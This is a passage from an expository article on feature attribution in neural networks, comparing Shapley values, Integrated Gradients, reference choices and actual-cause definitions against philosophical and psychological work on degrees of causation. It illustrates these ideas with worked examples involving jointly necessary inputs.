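| a is 1 in 90% of cases and b in 10%, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first row happens to match the Shapley value, and the second matches Integrated Gradients. In the last two rows, the rarer input gets nearly all the credit, as the lightning did. The unit and its actual input are the same in every row. Kaiserman can accept this result because the formula is explicitly relative to a context. But a user who sees only "a: 0.9" cannot tell that the number mostly reflects how often b equals 1.

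### More pollution or more of a cause

Baron and colleagues reject both Demirtas's view and Kaiserman's. Besides closeness to necessity and to sufficiency, they list at least five other ways in which philosophers have tried to measure degrees of causation:

| Basis of the measure | One cause is more of a cause than another if |
|---|---|
| Time | it is closer in time to the effect |
| Transfer | it passes more of a conserved quantity, such as energy, to the effect |
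| Number of routes | it belongs to more of the sets of causes that each brought about the effect |
| Possibility | it causes the effect in more possible worlds |
| Power | it has a stronger disposition to cause the effect |

Jointly necessary causes have the same number of routes to the effect, since they all belong to the one set that produced it. The other measures may rank one cause above another, but they don't always give the same order.

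The argument for degrees of causation that Baron and colleagues take most seriously is that some reasonable practices depend on them. Courts make one polluter pay more than another, and scientists ask which policy did more to spread a disease. Baron and colleagues agree that these practices are reasonable but deny that they depend on degrees of causation.

They use an example of Sartorio's in which people each release ten litres of toxic liquid by a lake. All of one person's liquid ends up in the water, while all but a drop of another's evaporates. The first person is more to blame, and we can explain why by saying that he caused more pollution, since the amount of pollution comes in degrees. We do not have to add that he was more of a cause *of* the pollution.

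This reply works less well for effects that do not come in amounts. If two people kill a third, neither causes more of the death. Baron and colleagues suggest that in such cases we rely on something else that comes in degrees, such as how hard each person hit the victim or how much of the planning each did. They also consider a company that goes bankrupt after one director's mild negligence loses it a million dollars and another's gross negligence loses it a hundred thousand. A court that holds the second director more liable can cite the degree of negligence.

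Baron and colleagues then generalise the point. Whenever someone says that one thing was more of a cause than another, we can ask why. The answer will involve some other quantity, such as a probability or an amount of energy, and we can use that quantity directly, which they call "cutting out the middleman".

An obvious worry is that the same move would let us eliminate causation itself, if causation is a kind of counterfactual dependence. Baron and colleagues grant that their argument so far shows only that we *can* do without degrees of causation. To show that we should, they argue that no single measure deserves to be called the measure of degrees of causation.

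Their example is the writing of their own paper. Suppose one author had the guiding idea but did little work, a second put in the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. The first was the most necessary, while the second was perhaps the closest to sufficient. The co-authors may owe the first the most gratitude for the idea and still expect her to do the revisions. The question of who contributed more is therefore incomplete until it specifies what is being compared, and "more causing" does not specify that.

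Could we combine the measures into one overall ranking? Baron and colleagues argue that we could not, by analogy with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a single ranking can meet four conditions together:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If every individual ranking puts one option ahead of another, so does the combined ranking.
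- The order of two options depends only on how the individual rankings order those two.
- No single individual ranking always decides the result.

To apply the theorem, we replace voters with measures and candidates with causes. Suppose the three authors, A, B and C, rank as follows:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A | B | C |
| Hours | B | C | A |
| Words | C | A | B |

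A beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority of measures can't be used to rank the three.

Arrow's theorem concerns methods that use only the order of the options. One could instead give ideas, hours and words numerical scores, and adding these up would always produce a consistent ranking. But someone would first have to decide how many hours are worth a hundred words. The total would depend on that exchange rate, which is not a fact about how the paper came to exist. So scores avoid the circle but still require the choice that Baron and colleagues object to.

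### Useful without being unique

In *Degrees of Token Causality*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy of science meeting, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg accept that the measures conflict but deny that this matters. They think degrees of causation can exist and be useful even if there is no unique way to establish them.

They argue that philosophers' examples have too few causes. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. A person with diabetes whose blood glucose drops one morning may have to consider the previous day's exercise, that morning's insulin and breakfast, and many other possible causes. A complete list of causes would be correct but of little use to someone deciding what to change. Degrees of causation help people select a few causes from the list.

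Illari and colleagues compare this with measuring diet. Nutrition researchers use several scoring systems for diet quality and disagree about what counts as ultra-processed food. They still agree that a poor diet causes many chronic diseases, and people can still decide what to eat. Similarly, one method measures how meals and exercise affect the probability, timing and intensity of a low-glucose episode, and users choose which of the three they care about.

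They also cite an experiment covering 16 domains, in which people made better choices when shown only the causal information relevant to the decision than when shown a complex causal model. With the most complex models, people did no better than with no information. This is good evidence that shorter lists of causes help, but weaker evidence for degrees of causation, because people were helped by seeing the cause with the highest probability of producing a given outcome.

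On the conflict between measures, Illari and colleagues side with Goh (2023), whose *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* argues that Sartorio's resources cannot explain away the widespread appearance of degrees. But Illari and colleagues concede that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Baron and colleagues demand a single ranking largely because they think responsibility requires one, so the two papers are closer than they first appear. Both groups accept several legitimate measures and no privileged one, but they disagree about whether to call what those measures capture "degrees of causation".

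Having several measures is harmless when they all rank the causes the same way, as when exercise comes out ahead of breakfast by probability, timing and intensity. With jointly necessary inputs, the choice of measure often determines the result. For the two-input unit, some measures produce a tie, some favour input a, and Kaiserman's measure can favour either input.

### Attribution scores as measurements

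Baron and colleagues hold that the sentence "a contributed two thirds of the output" is incomplete until someone names a quantity. A complete version would be "the slope with respect to a, added up along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), comes to 2/3". This is a true, checkable statement about the unit. It is equally true that a's average marginal contribution over both orders is 1/2. The two statements conflict only when someone calls both numbers "a's contribution" and asks which is right.

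Demirtas's view allows that there may be a correct answer, but Demirtas defends no particular measure, so an analyst who accepts the view still has no way to choose between 1/2 and 2/3. Kaiserman does supply a measure, but an analyst who uses it must state the probabilities. Illari and colleagues would let the analyst use either number to select inputs, as long as the quantity suits the decision. The two engineers in the earlier example needed neither number, since one could use the effect of switching an input off and the other the effect of halving it.

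So even philosophers who believe in degrees of causation give no support to a score unless the quantity it measures is specified. This matters because some scores combine several quantities. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of what an input adds alone and what the output loses without it, which are the sufficiency and necessity scores from Sartorio's puzzle. The assassin's score is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 when both bullets are necessary and (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 when either is enough, so someone who sees only that score cannot tell whether the victim would have lived if the assassin had not fired.

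## Choosing what the prediction is compared with

The five procedures tried on the two-input unit all compared the input (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0), where both inputs are missing. With a different reference, one input can get all the credit.

Take (1, 0) as the reference. The output there is still 0, so there is still a change of 1 to explain, but a has the value 1 in both the reference and the input. Only b differs, so b gets all the credit. With (0, 1) as the reference, a gets all of it. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients disagree about (0, 0) but agree about both of these:

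| Reference | Output at the reference | Shapley value for a and b | Integrated Gradients for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

At (0.6, 0.8) the unit is exactly at its threshold, because 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2. Any increase in either input from there adds to the output. The joint effect is 1 − 0.8 − 0.2 + 0 = 0, so the two methods agree.

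So attribution can single out one of two inputs that the output needed. But every row has the same unit, actual input and reference output, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Anyone who names a or b as the cause has to defend the choice of reference.

### References with a reason behind them

One good reason to choose a reference is that it actually occurred. Suppose the unit controls an alarm, and yesterday's log shows a at 1, b at 0 and the alarm silent. Today both inputs are at 1 and the alarm is ringing. The change in b made the difference between the two days, and anyone can check this in the log. This explains why the alarm *started*, but a was still necessary for it to ring. If both inputs had changed overnight, the earlier state would have been (0, 0), and the log would not help divide the credit between them.

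A rule can also supply the reference. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe a receptionist whose pens only administrative assistants may take. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has no pen to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. If the reference is what the rule allows, the assistant still takes a pen but the professor does not. Only the professor's act differs from what happened, so the professor gets all the credit.

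An engineer can do the same with a machine's specified operating range, or an auditor with a lender's written policy. The result then depends on a rule that readers can look up and dispute.

### References nobody chose

Many programs use a reference only because it is the default. Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations of gradient methods use a vector of zeros, which in an image usually means black. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's accumulated slope by its distance from the reference. With a black reference, a black pixel therefore gets exactly zero, however much the network relied on it. If a network recognises a mole by its black centre, the centre gets no credit with a black reference but can get a lot with a white one.

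*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that black or grey patches look empty to people but carry information for a network trained on particular images, so what counts as an empty image depends on the model. Filling a deleted area with something more natural can also fail. In one of the paper's examples, a model recognises a husky in a photograph by the snow in the background. A method that deletes the snow and reconstructs the missing area from its surroundings puts the snow back.

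The choice of reference has a large effect in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three references on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a score on which higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. These results are stronger evidence that the reference matters than that blurring is right, because tests that delete pixels must also replace them with something.

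Medical researchers have tried to define absence more carefully. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) deals with microscope slides that a network first converts into lists of numbers. A reference made of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the network, and one averaged over the data favours the more common diagnosis. For a slide with a tumour, the method therefore takes its reference from slides without one.

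*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) distinguishes two requirements. *Basic missingness* requires the model's output for the class in question to be close to neutral at the reference. *Semantic missingness* also requires the reference to be a plausible input that closely resembles the actual one but lacks evidence for the class. For a scan showing a disease, the reference would be a similar scan without the disease.

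Basic missingness rules out none of the references in the table for the two-input unit, since the output is 0 at all of them. Requiring the reference to resemble the actual input narrows the choice, but only once somebody decides how to measure resemblance. By straight-line distance, the closest point to (1, 1) with an output of 0 is (0.6, 0.8), and using it as the reference gives input a 0.8 of the credit. By the sum of the changes in the two inputs, the closest point is (0.5, 1), which gives input a all the credit. A doctor may have good grounds for asking how a scan differs from a healthy one, but several healthy scans may be equally plausible comparisons.

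Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, object to fixed references for another reason. Their example is the product *ab* with a reference of (2, 2). Integrated Gradients credits *a* with about 3.5 units at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although *a* is 3 both times. They call this misleading because the entire change in the output is due to *b*. That is true of the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), and Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to *a* and 285 to *b* when (3, 5) is the reference. But measured from (2, 2), *a* has changed as well, and raising it by 1 adds more to the product when *b* is large.

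They instead set one input to its actual value, average the output over the other inputs, and subtract the average result of setting that input to other values. Without further information, they assume that the input is equally likely to be set to any value in its range. The analyst then has to choose a range and a distribution instead of a single reference point.

### Averaging over common and rare cases

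Comparing an output with the average output over some population seems to avoid an arbitrary choice, since the reference comes from the data. The example of the spark and the oxygen shows how this comparison affects jointly necessary inputs.

Let oxygen be present with probability 0.9 and a spark with probability 0.1, independently, and let a fire need both. The average output is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. When both are present, the output is 1, so the amount to explain is 0.91. The other two averages we need are these:

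- With oxygen set to present and the spark left to chance, the average output is 0.1.
- With the spark set to present and oxygen left to chance, the average output is 0.9.

The Shapley value averages what an input adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Oxygen adds 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 if it comes first and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if second, for an average of 0.055. The spark adds 0.81 if it comes first and 0.9 if second, for an average of 0.855. The two values add up to 0.91, as completeness requires, and the spark gets more than fifteen times as much credit as the oxygen.

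More generally, let p be the probability of the input we are scoring and q the probability of the other. Coming first, the input raises the average from pq to q, which adds q(1 − p). Coming second, it raises the average from p to 1, which adds 1 − p. Half the sum is

Shapley value = ½(1 − p)(1 + q)

An input gets more credit when it is rarer and when the other input is more common. In the philosophers' example of Venus, oxygen is rare and lightning is common. Exchanging the probabilities to match gives oxygen 0.855 and the spark 0.055. If each is present half the time, each gets 0.375. Fire needs both inputs in all three cases, and swapping them would not change the function, so only their frequencies can explain why one gets more credit than the other.

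The fixed references are special cases of this formula. If both inputs are always absent in the population, p and q are 0 and each input gets 1/2. If oxygen is always present and sparks never occur, the spark gets 1 and oxygen gets 0, just as b got the full attribution when the reference was (1, 0).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend giving rarer values more credit. They discuss an objection by Sundararajan and Najmi, who give an example in which the output is the sum of two inputs that can each be 1 or 2. When both inputs are 2, they add the same amount to the sum, but the one that is less often 2 gets more credit. Janzing and colleagues reply that it should, because an input further from its average contributes more to how far the output is from its own average. An input that equals its average contributes nothing to that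 distance.

This reply works well for a sum, where each input accounts for a separate part of the distance. For the fire, it justifies part of the result. Sparks usually distinguish fires from non-fires in this population, so someone who wants to know why this case was unusual has reason to look at the spark first. But the spark's 0.855 still includes a portion that the spark and the oxygen produce only together. An analyst can also change every number by choosing a different population, and the oxygen gets zero attribution if the data come only from rooms full of oxygen.

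### How people choose between causes

Psychologists have studied whether people also pick causes by how unusual they are. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) asked participants who caused an effect that two employees produced together by logging in to a computer at the same time. When neither employee had broken a rule, 81.5% of participants said both were the cause. When one had broken company policy, 74 of 92 participants named her alone.

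*Causal Superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) examines whether one person's misconduct also makes the other person seem less of a cause. It cites an 1870 case, *Carter v. Towne*, in which the defendant sold gunpowder to a child who was later injured. The court held that the sale was not the cause of the injury, because the child's mother and aunt had negligently hidden the gunpowder where the child could get it.

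In their first experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and her husband Bill either buys or steals the right half. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each had caused the couple to own the pair. The second experiment used a computer that deletes emails when two people log in at once, and the third used a motion detector. Sue or her counterpart Suzy did the same thing in every version:

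| Experiment | Participants | Rating of Sue or Suzy when the other person followed the rules | Rating when the other person broke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookends, both needed | 60 | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Computer, both needed | 120 | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Motion detector, both needed | 240 across both versions | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Motion detector, either enough | (same experiment) | 4.62 | 4.53 |

Misconduct by one person lowered the rating of the other when the outcome needed both people, but made no significant difference when either was enough. The effect also appeared when the deleted emails contained viruses and participants thought the outcome was good, so it is not just a way of excusing innocent people from blame for something bad.

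A fourth experiment, with 120 participants, tested improbability instead of misconduct. A player had to get heads on a coin flip and roll more than a certain total with two dice to win. According to Icard and colleagues' summary, people were less inclined to credit the coin when the dice had to total more than 11 than when they had to total more than 2. The difference disappeared when either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win.

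Icard and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people imagine alternatives in proportion to how normal they are. If people imagine the cause absent, they consider whether it was necessary for the outcome, and if they imagine it present, they consider whether it would have been enough. The model also made the new prediction that when either cause is enough, people will see the more common one as more of a cause. Two studies confirmed this. In one scenario, a professor applies to two committees for new computers, and one committee approves either almost all applications or almost none, depending on the version. Compared with approval from a committee that almost always approves, a rare approval seems more of a cause when she needs both committees and less of one when either is enough.

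Later work has tested the same pattern in more detail. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a study with 1,008 participants, supports two further predictions of the model for outcomes that need two people's actions. Morris and colleagues asked about a man who draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar. They set the chance of drawing a winning ball from each box to one of ten values from 0.1 to 1, giving 100 combinations.

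In a game where winning required both balls, 999 participants gave a draw more credit when it was less likely and when the other draw was more likely. In a game where winning required only one winning ball, 1,013 participants gave a draw more credit when it was more likely. The average ratings correlated with predictions from a simplified version of Icard and colleagues' model at 0.73 in the first game and 0.64 in the second.

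The Shapley value matches the main pattern for causes that are both needed, since ½(1 − p)(1 + q) rises as p falls and as q rises. But it doesn't match the pattern for overdetermined effects. If either input is enough, the average output is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The input that comes first raises this to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½(1 − p)(1 − q). The two inputs always tie. Here are the scores for oxygen with probability 0.9 and a spark with probability 0.1, including an imaginary fire that either could start alone:

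| Measure | Both needed: oxygen | Both needed: spark | Either enough: oxygen | Either enough: spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.055 | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Simplified model of human judgement | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the second kind of case, too, making an input more common lowers its Shapley value, but it raises people's ratings. Even when both inputs are needed, Shapley values don't fully match the ratings. If the other input is certain, an input's Shapley value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as its own probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but Morris and colleagues found no effect of that probability on people's ratings over this range.

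People do not seem to divide a fixed total among the causes either. Kominsky and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people held every individually necessary cause fully responsible. Illari and colleagues review work by O'Neill in which participants rated each cause lower when there were more causes, but were sometimes completely confident that a cause was weak. That confidence counts against treating low ratings as mere uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the ratings are shares of the effect.

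The pen example shows that attributions based on a population average can differ sharply from ordinary judgement. Icard and colleagues report a version in which the professors always take pens, though they are not allowed to, and the assistants never do, though they are. Participants still tended to call the professor, not the assistant, the cause. With those frequencies as the reference, p is 1 for the professor and 0 for the assistant, so the Shapley value gives the professor 0 and the assistant 1. The frequencies record how often each group takes pens, which is a poor guide to whether they are allowed to.

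### Features that vary together

The spark and the oxygen were independent in the calculation above. When features are correlated, as most real ones are, the analyst must also decide what it means to leave a feature to chance. The value function specifies this through a rule for what the model outputs when only some features count as present.

The *interventional* value function keeps the present features at their actual values and draws the others from the whole population. The *conditional* value function draws the others only from cases that share those values. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the two generally agree only when the features are independent.

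Suppose that in a laboratory the igniter works only when the oxygen line is open. In 10% of sessions there are both oxygen and a spark, in 80% there is only oxygen, and in 10% there is neither. A model outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.1. For a session with both, the calculation goes as follows:

| Value function | Average output given oxygen | Average output given a spark | Oxygen's Shapley value | Spark's Shapley value |
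|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Conditional | 0.11 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.894 |

Under the conditional rule, knowing that there was a spark tells us that there was oxygen, so adding oxygen second doesn't change the prediction. Under the interventional rule, we add a spark to every session, including the 10% without oxygen, so adding oxygen second still changes the prediction in those sessions.

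Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional rule. In their simplest example, a model outputs its first feature and ignores the second. The two features are always equal, and both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the conditional Shapley value gives each feature 1/4. The second feature gets credit because the first can be inferred from it, although changing the second alone would never affect the output. The interventional value gives 1/2 to the first feature and 0 to the second.

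Their general argument distinguishes an object's properties from the numbers entered into the program. A person's age and income may influence each other or have a common cause, but the entries in the program's age and income fields are separate causes of its output, and an analyst can change one without changing the other. Setting some entries and letting the rest vary as usual is an intervention in Judea Pearl's sense, and the program's average output under that intervention is the interventional value. An analyst can calculate it without knowing how age and income are related in the world.

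SHAP was defined with conditional averages, which are hard to calculate, so the software approximated them with interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues concluded that interventional averages should have been in the definition, and that researchers who were trying to approximate the conditional averages more closely were making the results worse.

They also tested both rules on linear models and found that the interventional values were closer to the true contributions. This is weak evidence, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value for a linear model.

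*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both the conditional and interventional rules. The conditional rule requires a further model of how the features are related. The interventional rule feeds the network combinations that may never have appeared in its training data, such as a spark without oxygen in the laboratory example. The model in that example outputs 0 for this combination by definition, but a trained network could output anything, which would affect the scores. There is also a dispute about whether crediting an unused feature is always a mistake. An auditor who suspects that a lender's model uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity may want ethnicity to get some credit even if it is not an input.

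Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when an analyst wants to know what the network did with its inputs, provided the network's output is meaningful for the altered inputs. The conditional rule suits an analyst who wants to know what a feature indicates about the likely output.

Other researchers want attribution to account for how features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also credits a feature for its indirect effects, so a feature that the model ignores can still get credit if it influences one that the model uses. In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) want to separate what a feature passes on from what it adds. They compare this to a relay race in which runner A hands over late, runner B loses more time, and runner C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay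 that B added to A's.

To calculate this, they express each feature as a function of its direct causes and an independent random term. A feature's intrinsic contribution is the change in uncertainty about the network's output from learning that feature's random term, measured, for instance, as a change in explained variance. Since this depends on which other terms are already known, they average over all orders of learning the terms, as the Shapley value does, or only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The method requires a causal diagram of the features with no cycles and no unobserved common causes.

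In the laboratory, the oxygen line affects whether there can be a spark, so the only causal order puts oxygen first. Oxygen then accounts for about 1% of the variance in the output, and whatever else determines the spark accounts for the other 99%. Like the shares for the plants, these are shares of the variation across all sessions, not of a single output. When neither input causes the other, both orders are allowed, and the shares again depend on how often each input occurs. For independent oxygen and sparks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the intrinsic shares of the variance are 6% and 94%, the same proportions as 0.055 and 0.855.

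## Testing whether inputs are jointly necessary

Two of the procedures tried on the two-input unit did not fully divide the credit, but they are more useful for finding out how inputs combine. After the analyst fixes a reference, the removal test removes one input at a time, and the keeping test keeps only one input at a time.

Take three functions of two on/off inputs. Each outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 when both are off, so the change to explain, relative to (0, 0), is always 1.

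| Function | Fall on removing a, b | Rise on keeping a, b | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: min(a, b) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | +1 |
| OR: max(a, b) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Average: (a + b)/2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |

An analyst who ran only the removal test on the OR function, or only the keeping test on the AND function, might think that neither input mattered.

With two inputs, removing a and keeping b are the same run, so the results of one test follow from the other once we know the output at the reference. With three or more inputs, the tests use different runs. Here are four functions of three on/off inputs, all of them on:

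| The output is 1 when | Fall on removing any one | Rise on keeping any one |
|---|---|---|
| all three are on | 1 | 0 |
| at least one is on | 0 | 1 |
| at least two are on | 0 | 0 |
| an odd number are on | 1 | 1 |

The inputs are jointly necessary in the first and last rows, because removing any one removes the output. But in the last row, each input would also have produced the output alone. With two inputs, Mill could infer from joint necessity that neither produces anything by itself. That inference can fail with three inputs, and the keeping test shows when it does.

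Both tests give zero for every input when three inputs are on and any two would be enough, as when a committee of three votes unanimously under majority rule. Changing any one vote would not have changed the result, and one vote alone would not have been enough, but the result still depended entirely on the votes. The analyst has to change two inputs at a time to detect this dependence.

The analyst also has to specify which effect the inputs are supposed to be necessary for. The larger network from earlier, max(0, 2a + b − 2) + 3c + d, outputs 5 when all its inputs are 1. Of that output, 3 units come from c, 1 comes from d, and 1 requires both a and b. But if a lender approves applications that score at least 5, removing any of the four inputs prevents approval. All four are therefore jointly necessary for the decision, which can't be divided among them the way most of the score can.

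### Joint effects of larger sets

The formula for the joint effect of two inputs extends to any set. Let v(T) be the output when only the features in T count as present. For three inputs,

joint effect of a, b and c = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none)

In general, for a set S,

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of features in S. Game theorists call d(S) the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of the output that appears only when all of S is present, after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller sets. The dividends of the non-empty sets always add up to the total change from the reference. For the same four functions, they are:

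| The output is 1 when | Each single input | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three are on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| at least one is on | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| at least two are on | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| an odd number are on | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The dividends in each row add up to 1 when all three single inputs, all three pairs and the triple are counted. For pairs, a positive dividend suggests AND and a negative one suggests OR, but the sign doesn't reliably distinguish them for larger sets. The triple's dividend is +1 both in the first row, where the output needs all three inputs, and in the second, where any one is enough. The analyst therefore needs the whole row, or one of the interaction indices that summarise it.

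Computing every dividend quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because each subset of inputs needs its own run and 20 inputs have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Testing for joint necessity takes far fewer runs. If an output needs five of the 20 inputs, removing each input on its own will identify all five in 20 runs.

Random sampling is less efficient. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each input, a given set of five appears together in about one draw in 32, and a given set of ten in about one in 1,024. A run of 100 draws therefore has a 4% chance of missing the five and a 91% chance of missing the ten. Even a draw that contains all five doesn't identify them, because it usually contains seven or eight other inputs as well. Overdetermined effects are also hard to sample. If any one of five inputs is enough, only the draws that leave out all five, again about one in 32, show that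 the output depends on them.

Another shortcut is to remove the inputs one after another, putting an input back only if the output disappears without it. For 20 inputs this takes 20 runs. If adding inputs never lowers the output, the procedure ends with a set whose members are all necessary once the other inputs are removed. But for an OR function it ends with a single input, whichever the analyst tested last.

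### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause builds on the removal test. In its latest version, a set of values is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The values and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the values would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

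Each input to the AND function is an actual cause by itself, like the lightning and the match when a fire needs both. For the OR function, preventing the output requires changing both inputs, so the pair is the only actual cause. Chockler and Halpern reach the same result in *Explaining Image Classifiers* for a fire that either of two arsonists' matches would have started.

They also define a *sufficient cause*, which is a smallest set of values that guarantees the outcome in every situation the model allows. At least one of the values must also belong to an actual cause. If the two inputs can take any combination of values, the sufficient cause is the pair for AND and either input alone for OR, which is the reverse of the results for actual causes. So actual causes correspond to the removal test and sufficient causes to the keeping test.

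An earlier version of the definition allows the other variables to take values they did not actually have. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use this version to measure how close an input came to being decisive. They find the smallest number k of other changes that would have made the outcome depend on the input, and define the input's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1). If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the election, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. After a 5–4 win, each of the five winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

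Both AND inputs therefore have a responsibility of 1, and both OR inputs have ½. These values are not shares of the outcome, since they add up to 2 for the AND inputs and 11/6 for the eleven voters. But the measure detects the majority vote that both single-input tests missed. In a 3–0 vote, one other voter would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of ½.

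*Responsibility and Blame* also shows how much responsibility depends on the variables in the model. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. If the model includes only the two throws, either throw is enough to break the bottle, and Suzy and Billy each have a responsibility of ½. If it also includes which rock hits, Suzy still has ½ but Billy has 0. Halpern's later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), compares this approach with NESS, a legal test for whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Inputs to an AND function pass that test, and so do inputs to an OR function.

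Responsibility can also give equal scores to inputs with different roles. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that responsibility considers only the smallest group an input belongs to and ignores how many such groups there are. Suppose the output is 1 when c is on or when a and b are both on. When all three are on, changing the output to 0 requires removing c and either a or b. Each input has a responsibility of ½, although c belongs to both pairs and a and b belong to only one each. The removal test gives zero for all three. The keeping test distinguishes c from a and b, because c alone produces an output of 1 and neither a nor b does.

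### Inputs that depend on one another

All these tests run the network on altered inputs, some of which may be impossible in practice. Suppose two fields on a form always have the same value, and a network has learned to output 1 when both are on and 0 when both are off. The AND, OR and average functions all fit these cases. They differ only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data, but the removal and keeping tests depend entirely on those two inputs. Two networks that agree on every real form could therefore give opposite test results. Each result would be correct for its network, but neither would describe how the network behaves on real forms.

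One solution is to allow only changes that respect the relationships between features. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) combine a network with a causal model of its inputs and find all the actual causes of a prediction. In their main example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor.

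If the applicant's expenses were not high, the score would fall to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Correcting only the negative cashflow would leave the score high, because in the causal model this applicant would then have unsecured exposure. But if the analyst corrects the cashflow while holding unsecured exposure at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cashflow is also a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition. An ordinary removal test that let the other features respond would not identify this second cause.

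Finding every cause takes a long search because each feature can be changed, held at its actual value or left to respond to the others, which gives about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations for 28 features. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output for whole groups of combinations and discards any group in which the prediction cannot change. It finished every test with up to 28 features within a limit of 180 seconds, but none with 34. Exhaustive search handled only up to 20 features. The algorithm requires on/off inputs, so it cannot handle photographs. Among the 115 completed tests, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause and 18.3% had none.

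Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects households in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, for reviews of benefit errors. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were spurious according to the causal model. In their artificial tests, they recovered only a third of the true minimal causes when they made the same assumption.

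These figures are good evidence that the assumption matters, but they depend on the causal model being correct. For SNAP, the researchers built that model from the programme's regulations. Janzing and colleagues treat the entries on a form separately from the household they describe. On their view, a "spurious" cause may still be a real fact about the network, though it is not a fact about any household that could apply.

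### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Some researchers replace yes-or-no tests with probabilities. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, start from a distribution of inputs that the analyst wants to compare. The sufficiency of a condition is the proportion of cases meeting it that have the outcome. Its necessity is the proportion of cases with the outcome that meet it. Suppose a and b are each on half the time, independently:

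| Function | Sufficiency of a being on | Necessity of a being on | Smallest conditions with a sufficiency of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | 1 | a and b together |
| OR | 1 | ⅔ | a alone; b alone |

The necessity score and the removal test can give different results. Removing a from the OR function at (1, 1) doesn't change the output, but a's necessity is ⅔ because a is on in two of the three combinations that produce the output. The scores also depend on the input distribution, so common oxygen and a rare spark have the same necessity for a fire but very different sufficiencies.

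Watson and colleagues show that the value function behind the Shapley value is a measure of sufficiency, because it fixes some features and averages the output over the rest. Their procedure lists the smallest conditions whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, rather than averaging these scores into one number per feature. It also reports how many of the cases with the outcome those conditions cover together. This is a clear advantage for jointly necessary inputs, because the AND function produces the single entry "a and b" without dividing credit between the two.

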